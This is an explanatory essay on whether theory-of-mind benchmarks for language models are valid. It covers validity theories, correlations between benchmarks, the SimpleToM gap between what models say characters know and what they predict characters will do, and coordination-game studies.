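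Gernsbacher and Yergeau's evidence varies in strength. They list many studies in which theory-of-mind scores didn't significantly predict empathy or everyday social skills, including one of 398 children. Such lists can mislead, because a study can miss a modest relationship if it has few participants or if most of them score near the maximum. An average over 27 samples is stronger evidence.

A more basic problem with the Eyes Test is that its pictures come from magazines, and nobody knows what the people in them were feeling. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties* (Higgins, Savalei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the designers chose the answers themselves and then tried the items on 225 people. They kept an item if at least half picked the intended word and no more than a quarter picked the same wrong one. In a later study in China, more than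 60% of participants chose a "wrong" word for one item, and the researchers changed the answer key.

Higgins and colleagues also analysed the test's results in nine samples of 558 to 9,267 people. If the test measured a single ability, people's answers to its 36 items should correlate in a particular pattern, but they didn't in any sample. Grouping the items into positive, negative and neutral emotions didn't fit the data either. Researchers still use the test partly because it doesn't give nearly every adult a near-perfect score, as most theory-of-mind tests do. Wang and colleagues advise caution about giving picture tests like this one to models that can process images.

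*The theory of mind construct in adulthood* describes a growing consensus that the construct is too vague and that researchers should divide it into components. If theory of mind does have separate components, the weak correlations between tests would be less surprising, because each test may measure a different real ability. No single test would then support a claim about theory of mind as a whole, for people or for models.

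### What would count as theory of mind in a model

Hu and colleagues describe three claims about a model. The first is that it matches people's answers, and the second is that it matches the computation behind those answers. The third, stronger claim adds that this computation uses something like a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and works backwards from the action to the mental state.

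Hu and colleagues think tests should examine the computation behind a behaviour, and illustrate this with the mirror test. An experimenter puts a red dot on an animal's forehead and shows it a mirror. If the animal reaches for its forehead, it apparently recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. The robot would pass, but this wouldn't show that it recognises itself or that the test is useless for animals.

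They want evidence that a model applies the right principle in a new setting. In the AGENT benchmark, for example, a model might train on scenes in which someone saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit, then take a test in which the shortcut is a hole in a barrier. They also suggest looking inside models for representations of beliefs and goals.

Researchers can't yet show that a language model infers mental states the way people do, partly because psychologists disagree about how people do it. People may work from a theory of how minds produce actions, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or read mental states fairly directly from visible cues.

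The behavioural reply is that a capacity is simply what a system reliably does. People credit a friend with understanding others because he responds well in many situations, without needing to examine his brain. The mirror robot is a poor counterexample because it would also touch its forehead on seeing a red dot on a wall. On this view, a model would have theory of mind if it handled new stories, matched controls and long conversations as dependably as people do, by whatever means, which requires far more than a high score on one benchmark.

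The two positions are closer in practice than they seem. No test can cover every situation, so someone who cares only about behaviour still has to predict how a model will do in untested ones. Knowing how the model reaches its answers helps them predict this, as in Ullman's example of the memorised multiplication table. The positions differ only on a system that does everything people do but by different means, and whether that counts as theory of mind depends largely on how the term is defined.

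Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, asks what validity itself consists in, and compares three accounts.

On Borsboom's causal account, a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores, as heat makes the liquid in a thermometer rise. Suitable evidence would show that a model internally represents where Sally thinks the marble is, and that altering this representation changes the model's answer. Freiesleben doubts that researchers can yet meet this standard for complex abilities, since they have mostly found mechanisms for narrower ones such as addition. Hu and colleagues cite a study by Jamali and colleagues (2023) that found information about true and false beliefs inside language models, but such information can be present without affecting the answer.

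The inferential account, which Messick proposed and Kane refined, is about what people conclude from a score and how they use it. Suppose a company uses FANToM to choose a chatbot that will brief staff who missed a meeting. It would need evidence that high-scoring models keep track of who has heard what in real meetings, and it should consider the consequences of their mistakes. The account doesn't require theory of mind to exist inside the model. Freiesleben objects that it gives little help in saying what theory of mind is, and makes validity depend on so many considerations that it's hard to tell where anyone has established it.

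Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account, in which a construct gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a web of expected relationships between the construct, other constructs and things researchers can observe. Researchers would first draw up the network, then build benchmarks for the narrow tasks in it and check whether scores from many models correlate where the network predicts a relationship and not elsewhere. For reasoning, he borrows a well-supported theory of human abilities, which predicts a link with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. Testing such a network is easier with models than with people, because a model can take any number of tests.

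Doing this for theory of mind would be harder because the human evidence doesn't supply a comparable network. Two popular tests correlate at .09 in people, so it's unclear whether a model's scores on them should agree. Freiesleben recommends suspecting the benchmark first when theory and data conflict, but he accepts that there is no straightforward way to tell whether the benchmark or the theory is at fault.

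Sühr and colleagues also note that models with more parameters and more training tend to do better on many benchmarks at once, so scores on two tests can correlate even if the tests share nothing more specific than this general improvement. Correlation between theory-of-mind tests is therefore weak evidence that they measure theory of mind, unless they correlate more strongly with each other than with, say, tests of mathematics.

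Wang and colleagues argue that, in practice, how a model behaves towards its users may matter more than whether it possesses theory of mind. Users may not want everything from a model that they would welcome from a perceptive friend. An assistant that guesses their intentions too accurately can seem intrusive, and someone using a navigation system mainly wants it to be quick and reliable. Wang and colleagues want researchers to find out which behaviours people value in each setting and build benchmarks around those.

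They would also test models in conversation. Of 23 classic human tests that Quesque and Rossetti reviewed, 17 make the test taker a passive observer, but people in conversation can notice and correct misunderstandings. A benchmark could count how many turns a model needs to understand what a user means, or measure how much the model's guesses improve with feedback.

An advantage of this approach is that the user knows the right answer. She can say whether a chatbot has understood why she is upset, whereas readers can only guess whether a character like Felix would have minded losing sight of the watermelon. But users may also reward flattery, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of understanding. Correctly predicting something about the user that she hadn't yet told the chatbot would be stronger evidence.

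## Whether scores agree with each other and predict behaviour

If theory-of-mind benchmarks have criterion validity, models that do well on story-based tests should also do well when they interact with someone. Convergent validity is easier to check. If the benchmarks have it, a model that scores higher than another on one of them should usually score higher on the others.

### Two correlations worked by hand

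In 2026, Chung and colleagues tested 12 models on nine benchmarks, which makes it possible to check whether scores on different benchmarks agree. Seven of the models are ordinary language models. The other five, including Jev, are "typed decision models", which choose among the options they receive and attach a probability to each.

A rank correlation measures how far two benchmarks put the models in the same order. It is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For each model, *d* is the difference between its two ranks, and for *n* models

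*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

With 12 models, the denominator is 12 × 143 = 1,716.

The table ranks the models on two pairs of benchmarks. The first pair is BigToM and ToMBench, and the second is ToMi and SimpleToM. ToMBench covers varied social tasks, including questions about emotions and non-literal speech. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses two-sentence stories to test whether models can predict and judge what people do. The two models ranked 9.5 tied for ninth place.

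| Model | BigToM | ToMBench | *d*² | ToMi | SimpleToM | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9.5 | 42.25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 36 |
| Open-Jev-2B | 6 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 9.5 | 56.25 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 7 | 9 | 4 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 8 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
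| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Valen | 10 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 64 |
| OpenJev-0.6B | 11 | 12 | 1 | 11 | 7 | 16 |
| Tiny-Jev | 12 | 11 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Total | | | 26 | | | 284.5 |

The models rank in nearly the same order on BigToM and ToMBench (*ρ* = 1 − 156/1,716 = 0.91), but their rankings on ToMi and SimpleToM are unrelated (*ρ* = 1 − 1,707/1,716 = 0.01).

With only twelve models, these correlations are uncertain. If the models were a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 0.70 to 0.97 for the first correlation and −0.57 to 0.58 for the second, so ToMi and SimpleToM might still agree moderately. Ranks can also exaggerate tiny differences. For example, GPT-4o mini is one place above Luna on BigToM because of a difference of about one question in 1,200. The scores also come from subsets of the benchmarks, and ToMi's subset has only 254 questions.

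Mixing two types of model could also distort the results, but the contrast remains among the seven ordinary language models alone, where the correlations are 0.75 and −0.18.

### Eight benchmarks that agree and one that doesn't

In the same calculation for all 36 pairs of benchmarks, eight of the nine benchmarks correlate with each other at between 0.62 and 0.94, with an average of 0.80. The exception is SimpleToM, whose correlations with the other eight range from −0.17 to 0.24.

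Control questions account for some of the 0.80 average, which makes it weaker evidence of convergent validity than it appears. Chung and colleagues' scores include 920 of these questions, and removing them changes some results enough to reverse a ranking. Jev leads GPT-3.5 by 73.2% to 71.6% on average across the nine benchmarks, but trails by 69.1% to 70.9% without the controls.

Removing BigToM's controls raises its correlation with ToMBench from 0.91 to 0.97, so scores on the questions that require more reasoning about minds agree best with ToMBench. Removing ToMi's controls lowers its correlation with ToMBench from 0.77 to 0.27 and leaves its correlation with SimpleToM at about zero.

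Across the 12 models, scores on ToMi's belief questions correlate at −0.46 with scores on its control questions, so models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other. Valen, for example, got 75% of the belief questions right but only 47.5% of the controls, while Jev got 50% and 82%. Fixed habits could produce this pattern, because a model that tends to name an object's first location will do well on false-belief questions and badly on questions about where the object is now. But there were only 96 belief questions, so several models' ranks could easily change if the test were repeated.

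### General ability as a rival explanation

Stronger models tend to do better on almost any test, so two benchmarks can agree without measuring theory of mind.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, measured how strongly models' scores correlate across largely unrelated tasks. He used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, whose tasks include detecting sarcasm, recommending films and naming the shape that a piece of code draws. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. The highest was 0.93, between two tasks about recalling the attributes of listed objects, and the lowest was 0.11.

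Model size explains part of this agreement. For each task, Kearns fitted a curve that predicts a model's score from its number of parameters, then correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores across tasks. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Among models of the same size, those that do well on one task still tend to do well on others. Differences in the amount and quality of their training could be one reason.

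By this standard, a correlation of 0.80 between theory-of-mind benchmarks isn't especially impressive. It is higher than 0.64, but some of Kearns's tasks have fewer than 200 questions, and random error in short tests weakens correlations. The two figures also come from different samples of models.

Scores from the same models on a mathematics test would show how much general ability contributes. Suppose that two theory-of-mind benchmarks, *x* and *y*, correlate at 0.9, and that each also correlates at 0.9 with a mathematics benchmark, *z*. The correlation that remains after allowing for mathematics is

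(*r*ₓᵧ − *r*ₓ𝓏*r*ᵧ𝓏) / √((1 − *r*ₓ𝓏²)(1 − *r*ᵧ𝓏²)) = (0.9 − 0.81) / 0.19 = 0.47

If each benchmark correlated with mathematics at only 0.6, the correlation between them after controlling for mathematics would be 0.84. A raw correlation of 0.9 can therefore be strong or fairly weak evidence of a shared social ability, depending on how strongly the benchmarks correlate with mathematics.

Chung and colleagues did not test mathematics, but BigToM's control questions are a rough substitute, because a model can answer them without separating a character's belief from the facts. Scores on the controls correlate with ToMBench scores at 0.67, compared with 0.97 for BigToM's other questions. This is only weak evidence that the two benchmarks have more in common than general competence, because every model scored between 91% and 98% on the controls, and such a narrow range can itself lower the correlation.

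Kearns also tried to separate abilities from model size with factor analysis, which explains many test scores by a few hidden abilities plus error. The standard version produced one dominant factor, accounting for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Kearns interprets this factor as a proxy for size. In his own version, hidden abilities depend on the number of parameters, and scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. This gave three main factors, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%.

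The S-shaped curve seems to be mostly responsible for this result, since Kearns got nearly the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%) when he used the curve but left out model size. His version also predicted scores on unseen tasks slightly better than a rival method, but the difference was not statistically significant. The third factor was strongest on tasks that require keeping track of changes, such as following objects as people swap them, and it appeared mostly in the largest models. State tracking may thus be partly separate from other abilities in models, so a study of theory of mind should measure it separately.

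### An old model level with a new one

GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, averaged 71.6% across the nine benchmarks, and GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, averaged 70.9%. If these benchmarks mainly measured general ability, the newer model should have easily beaten the older one.

The settings probably lowered Luna's scores. Chung and colleagues ran it at low reasoning effort and told all the ordinary language models to answer with only the letter of an option. GPT-3.5 doesn't reason before answering anyway, so these settings barely affected it, but Luna may have lost much of its advantage. Luna was still nine points ahead on Hi-ToM, where working through the story step by step should help most.

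GPT-3.5's scores are also surprisingly high compared with earlier results for models of that name.

| Questions | GPT-3.5, earlier study | GPT-3.5, Chung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BigToM, predicting actions | about 60% | 93% |
| Hi-ToM, all | 31.5% | 55.8% |
| SimpleToM, all | 24.4% | 55.2% |
| SimpleToM, what the character knows | 36.5% | 89.6% |

GPT-4o mini's score on SimpleToM rose much less, from 52.0% in Gu and colleagues' study to 57.7% in the later one, so an easier subset can't explain the whole jump. The two studies may have used different versions of GPT-3.5 or different prompts, and later versions may have been trained on some of the questions. Chung and colleagues reached the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers, so it would be worth confirming which version they tested. Until someone does, the near tie is weak evidence about progress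 since 2023. It also doesn't rule out that Luna would do better with more time to reason.

### What Mary knows and what Mary does

SimpleToM's disagreement with the other benchmarks comes from what it asks. In one of Gu and colleagues' stories, Mary is in a supermarket, taking a can of Pringles to the till. The chips inside have gone mouldy. There are three questions:

- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
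- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
- She paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The story never says that Mary "doesn't notice" the mould, so a correct answer requires inferring that she can't see into the closed can. The other stories cover ten kinds of situation in which people lack information, such as hidden flaws in second-hand goods or misconduct that nobody witnessed. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 that all three human checkers judged valid in every respect.

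| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was that reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.2% | 23.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 93.5% | 35.3% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.0% | 40.6% | 22.3% |

GPT-4o mini correctly answered that the character was unaware in 93% of the stories, but it predicted the right action in only 41%. Guessing would give 50% on each question. So in at least 52% of the stories, it answered that the character didn't know something but predicted that she would act as if she knew it.

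Larger models did better, but most still had a wide gap between their scores on awareness and on predicting behaviour. GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered more than 95% of the awareness questions correctly but scored at least 30 points lower on predicting behaviour. The exception was o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which predicted 84.1% of the actions correctly.

The gap also appears in newer models. In Chung and colleagues' results, the right-hand column combines the questions about behaviour and judgement.

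| Model | Awareness | Behaviour and judgement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.2% | 55.4% |
| Jev | 89.2% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 87.2% | 31.0% |
| Valen | 59.9% | 82.7% |
| OpenJev-0.6B | 3.7% | 83.5% |

Across all 12 models, the two columns correlate at −0.33. Since two thirds of the questions are in the right-hand column, some models that do poorly on awareness still rank high on SimpleToM. This largely explains why its rankings differ from those of the other benchmarks.

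The bottom row shows a flaw in the test. OpenJev-0.6B, a very small model, nearly always said that the character was aware of the problem, yet it had the highest score on behaviour and judgement. Those answers can't have followed from its answers about awareness. The main character is unaware in every SimpleToM story, so a model that always answered "reasonable" would get every judgement right, just as a model that always answered "didn't know" would pass the faux pas test. The remedy for both tests is to add stories in which the character does know. If Mary has seen the mould, for example, the right prediction is that she will report it.

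The flaw doesn't explain the stronger models' poor scores. A model that assumed people never know anything would do well on all three questions, and these models did badly on two. Their errors consistently match what someone who knew about the mould would do. The question may encourage this, because "report the mould" is one of the options and mentioning mould in a two-sentence story makes it seem important. "Reasonable" is also ambiguous, because buying mouldy chips is a bad outcome even if Mary couldn't have known. Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three questions more consistently than models do, so the wording is probably not the whole explanation.

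Chung and colleagues tried adding the awareness question to the prompt before asking Jev to predict behaviour in 200 further SimpleToM stories.

| Text added to the prompt | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.0% |
| The awareness question, without an answer | 80.5% |
| The question and Jev's own answer | 88.5% |
| The question and the opposite answer | 75.5% |

Most of the gain came from adding the question of what the character knows. Jev scored higher than with no reminder even when the question was followed by the opposite of its own answer, and that opposite answer was usually wrong. This suggests that Jev could make the inference but often didn't unless prompted. Its own answers raised the score further, but that isn't evidence that it tracked each character, because the right answer was always "No". With "No" filled in for every story, all 200 of Jev's predictions were the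 same as with its own answers. Reminders didn't help every model, and OpenJev-0.6B's score fell from 69.5% to 59% when the question was added.

The distinction matters to chatbot users because someone who asks why a customer didn't complain is unlikely to ask first whether the customer knew about the fault.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

SimpleToM still consists only of questions about a character. A more demanding criterion is how a model behaves when its own success depends on someone else.

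In *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) call the ability to predict others' behaviour "literal" theory of mind, and the ability to respond rationally to that behaviour "functional" theory of mind. For example, when a model plays rock, paper, scissors against a partner who always plays rock, it uses literal theory of mind to predict another rock and functional theory of mind to respond with paper.

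With people, testing whether they can predict a partner's behaviour is often enough, because someone who expects their opponent to play rock will normally play paper. Riemer and colleagues argue that this inference depends on consistent reasoning from one question to the next, which current models don't reliably show. They found that many open models predicted their partners' behaviour well but had trouble adapting to it, even when the partner followed a very simple rule. They conclude that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are "broken" because they never test how a model adapts to a new partner.

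This criticism seems too strong as a verdict on the benchmarks. A benchmark can be a valid test of prediction, and it misleads only when someone reads the score as evidence of how a model will act. The criticism also applies in reverse, because acting successfully does not always require prediction. A player can learn to beat a partner who always plays rock by repeating whatever won last time. Success in a simple game is therefore no better proof of theory of mind than success on a simple story.

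### A game of matching words

In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) designed a game in which players get only one attempt, so they can't use trial and error. It uses a Schelling point, a choice that people converge on without communicating because each expects the other to find it obvious. For example, two friends who lose each other at a station might both go to the big clock.

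Two copies of the same model play a game in which one is told it is a tailor and the other a surgeon. Both see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches" in random order, and they win if they choose the same word. The best choice depends on what information each copy has, which the instructions state explicitly.

| What the players know | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both know the other's profession | Stitches | It suits both professions |
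| Only the tailor knows the other's profession | Scalpel | The surgeon can't allow for a partner she knows nothing about, so the tailor must choose her word |
| Neither knows | Bicycle | It is the only word that favours neither profession |

The middle case requires the most care in separating what each person knows. The tailor knows that "stitches" would suit them both, but has to ignore this because the surgeon doesn't know it. The surgeon can choose "scalpel" with some confidence because she knows that her partner knows who she is.

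Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on ten such scenarios. Using three different prompts, they asked the models to give only a word, to think step by step, or to think about what the other player knew. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a frontier model from 2026, chose the expected word almost every time in the first two situations with all three prompts. Most of the other models chose it only 20% to 30% of the time in the second. In the third, most chose it 10% to 30% of the time with the prompt about the other player's knowledge and almost never with the other two. Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled in the third situation without that prompt.

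Two players who chose at random would both choose the expected word about 6% of the time (one in 16). Players would never match if each chose the word for their own profession. Rocca and colleagues found that this self-centred choice caused most of the failures when neither player knew the other.

They also found many games in which both players correctly described who knew what and still chose different words. Story benchmarks that test only whether a model can tell who knows what would not detect this kind of failure.

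The expected answer isn't always the only sensible one. A tailor who knows nothing about the other player could guess from "scalpel" and "stitches" in the list that the partner is a surgeon, and choose "stitches" as the word that connects the other two. A surgeon reasoning the same way from "fabric" would also choose "stitches". Rocca and colleagues would count this match as accidental. They have no results from people, so nobody knows whether people would settle on "bicycle".

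Gemini 3.1 Pro also had an unusual advantage, because it wrote the scenarios, using its own associations between words and professions, and then judged the reasoning of all the models, including itself. Its lead seems too large for this to explain all of it, but testing the models on scenarios written by people would settle the question. Each model played only ten games in each combination of situation and prompt. With ten games, a success rate of 30% has a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 60%, and even ten wins are compatible with a true rate of 72%.

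### What a failure to act can mean

A model can lose these games for reasons that have little to do with other minds. It may not understand the rules, or it may correctly predict what its partner will do and then choose a poor response. Understanding the rules and choosing a good response are auxiliary demands, like the typing that probably held back the Dutch schoolchildren.

Rocca and colleagues' first situation works as a partial control. When both players know each other's profession, a model can find "stitches" by looking for a word that fits both professions, without tracking separately what each player knows. Even so, most models failed to agree on a word in more than half of the games. Some associated the words with professions in unexpected ways, and some invented goals, such as choosing an original word. A model that can't win this version may fail the harder ones for the same reasons,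 so its low scores on those are weak evidence about its theory of mind. The results would be clearer if the harder versions were compared only on scenarios where the model had won the easy one.

Another control would be to tell the model what its partner will choose. If the tailor is told that the surgeon will say "scalpel" and still chooses "fabric", it has trouble understanding the game or planning a response. If it now chooses "scalpel", it had earlier failed either to predict the surgeon's choice or to use that prediction. The same check would make Riemer and colleagues' distinction easier to interpret. A model told that its partner always plays rock should have no trouble playing paper.

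Prompting also matters, as the results for Jev and Gemini 3.1 Pro show. Jev's reminder helped some models and not others. A developer could include the reminder in a product's instructions so that users never have to supply it, but it would need to work across many situations and models. Instructions to consider what other people know could also push a model towards assuming that they know nothing, which would raise its SimpleToM score but make it tiresome to work with.

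Evidence on the newest models is mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show that failures in open models don't represent frontier models, at least in one small game. But GPT-5 still had SimpleToM's gap between knowledge and behaviour in 2025, and Luna had it in 2026 when given little time to reason. o1-preview's success suggests that more reasoning might close much of Luna's gap, which could be tested by running the same questions at a higher reasoning setting.

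None of these studies measures criterion validity directly. To do that, researchers would have to give the same models both a story benchmark and a task in which they interact with someone, then check whether the benchmark scores predict success on the task. Rocca and colleagues contrast their results with high scores on older tests, but they didn't run those tests on their 14 models. The models that did best in the game might also have done best on FANToM or BigToM. If so, the benchmarks would be useful for ranking models even though their percentages overstated how well those models coordinate. Any such study should include a test of general ability, because Gemini 3.1 Pro is also the strongest model in the sample at most other things.
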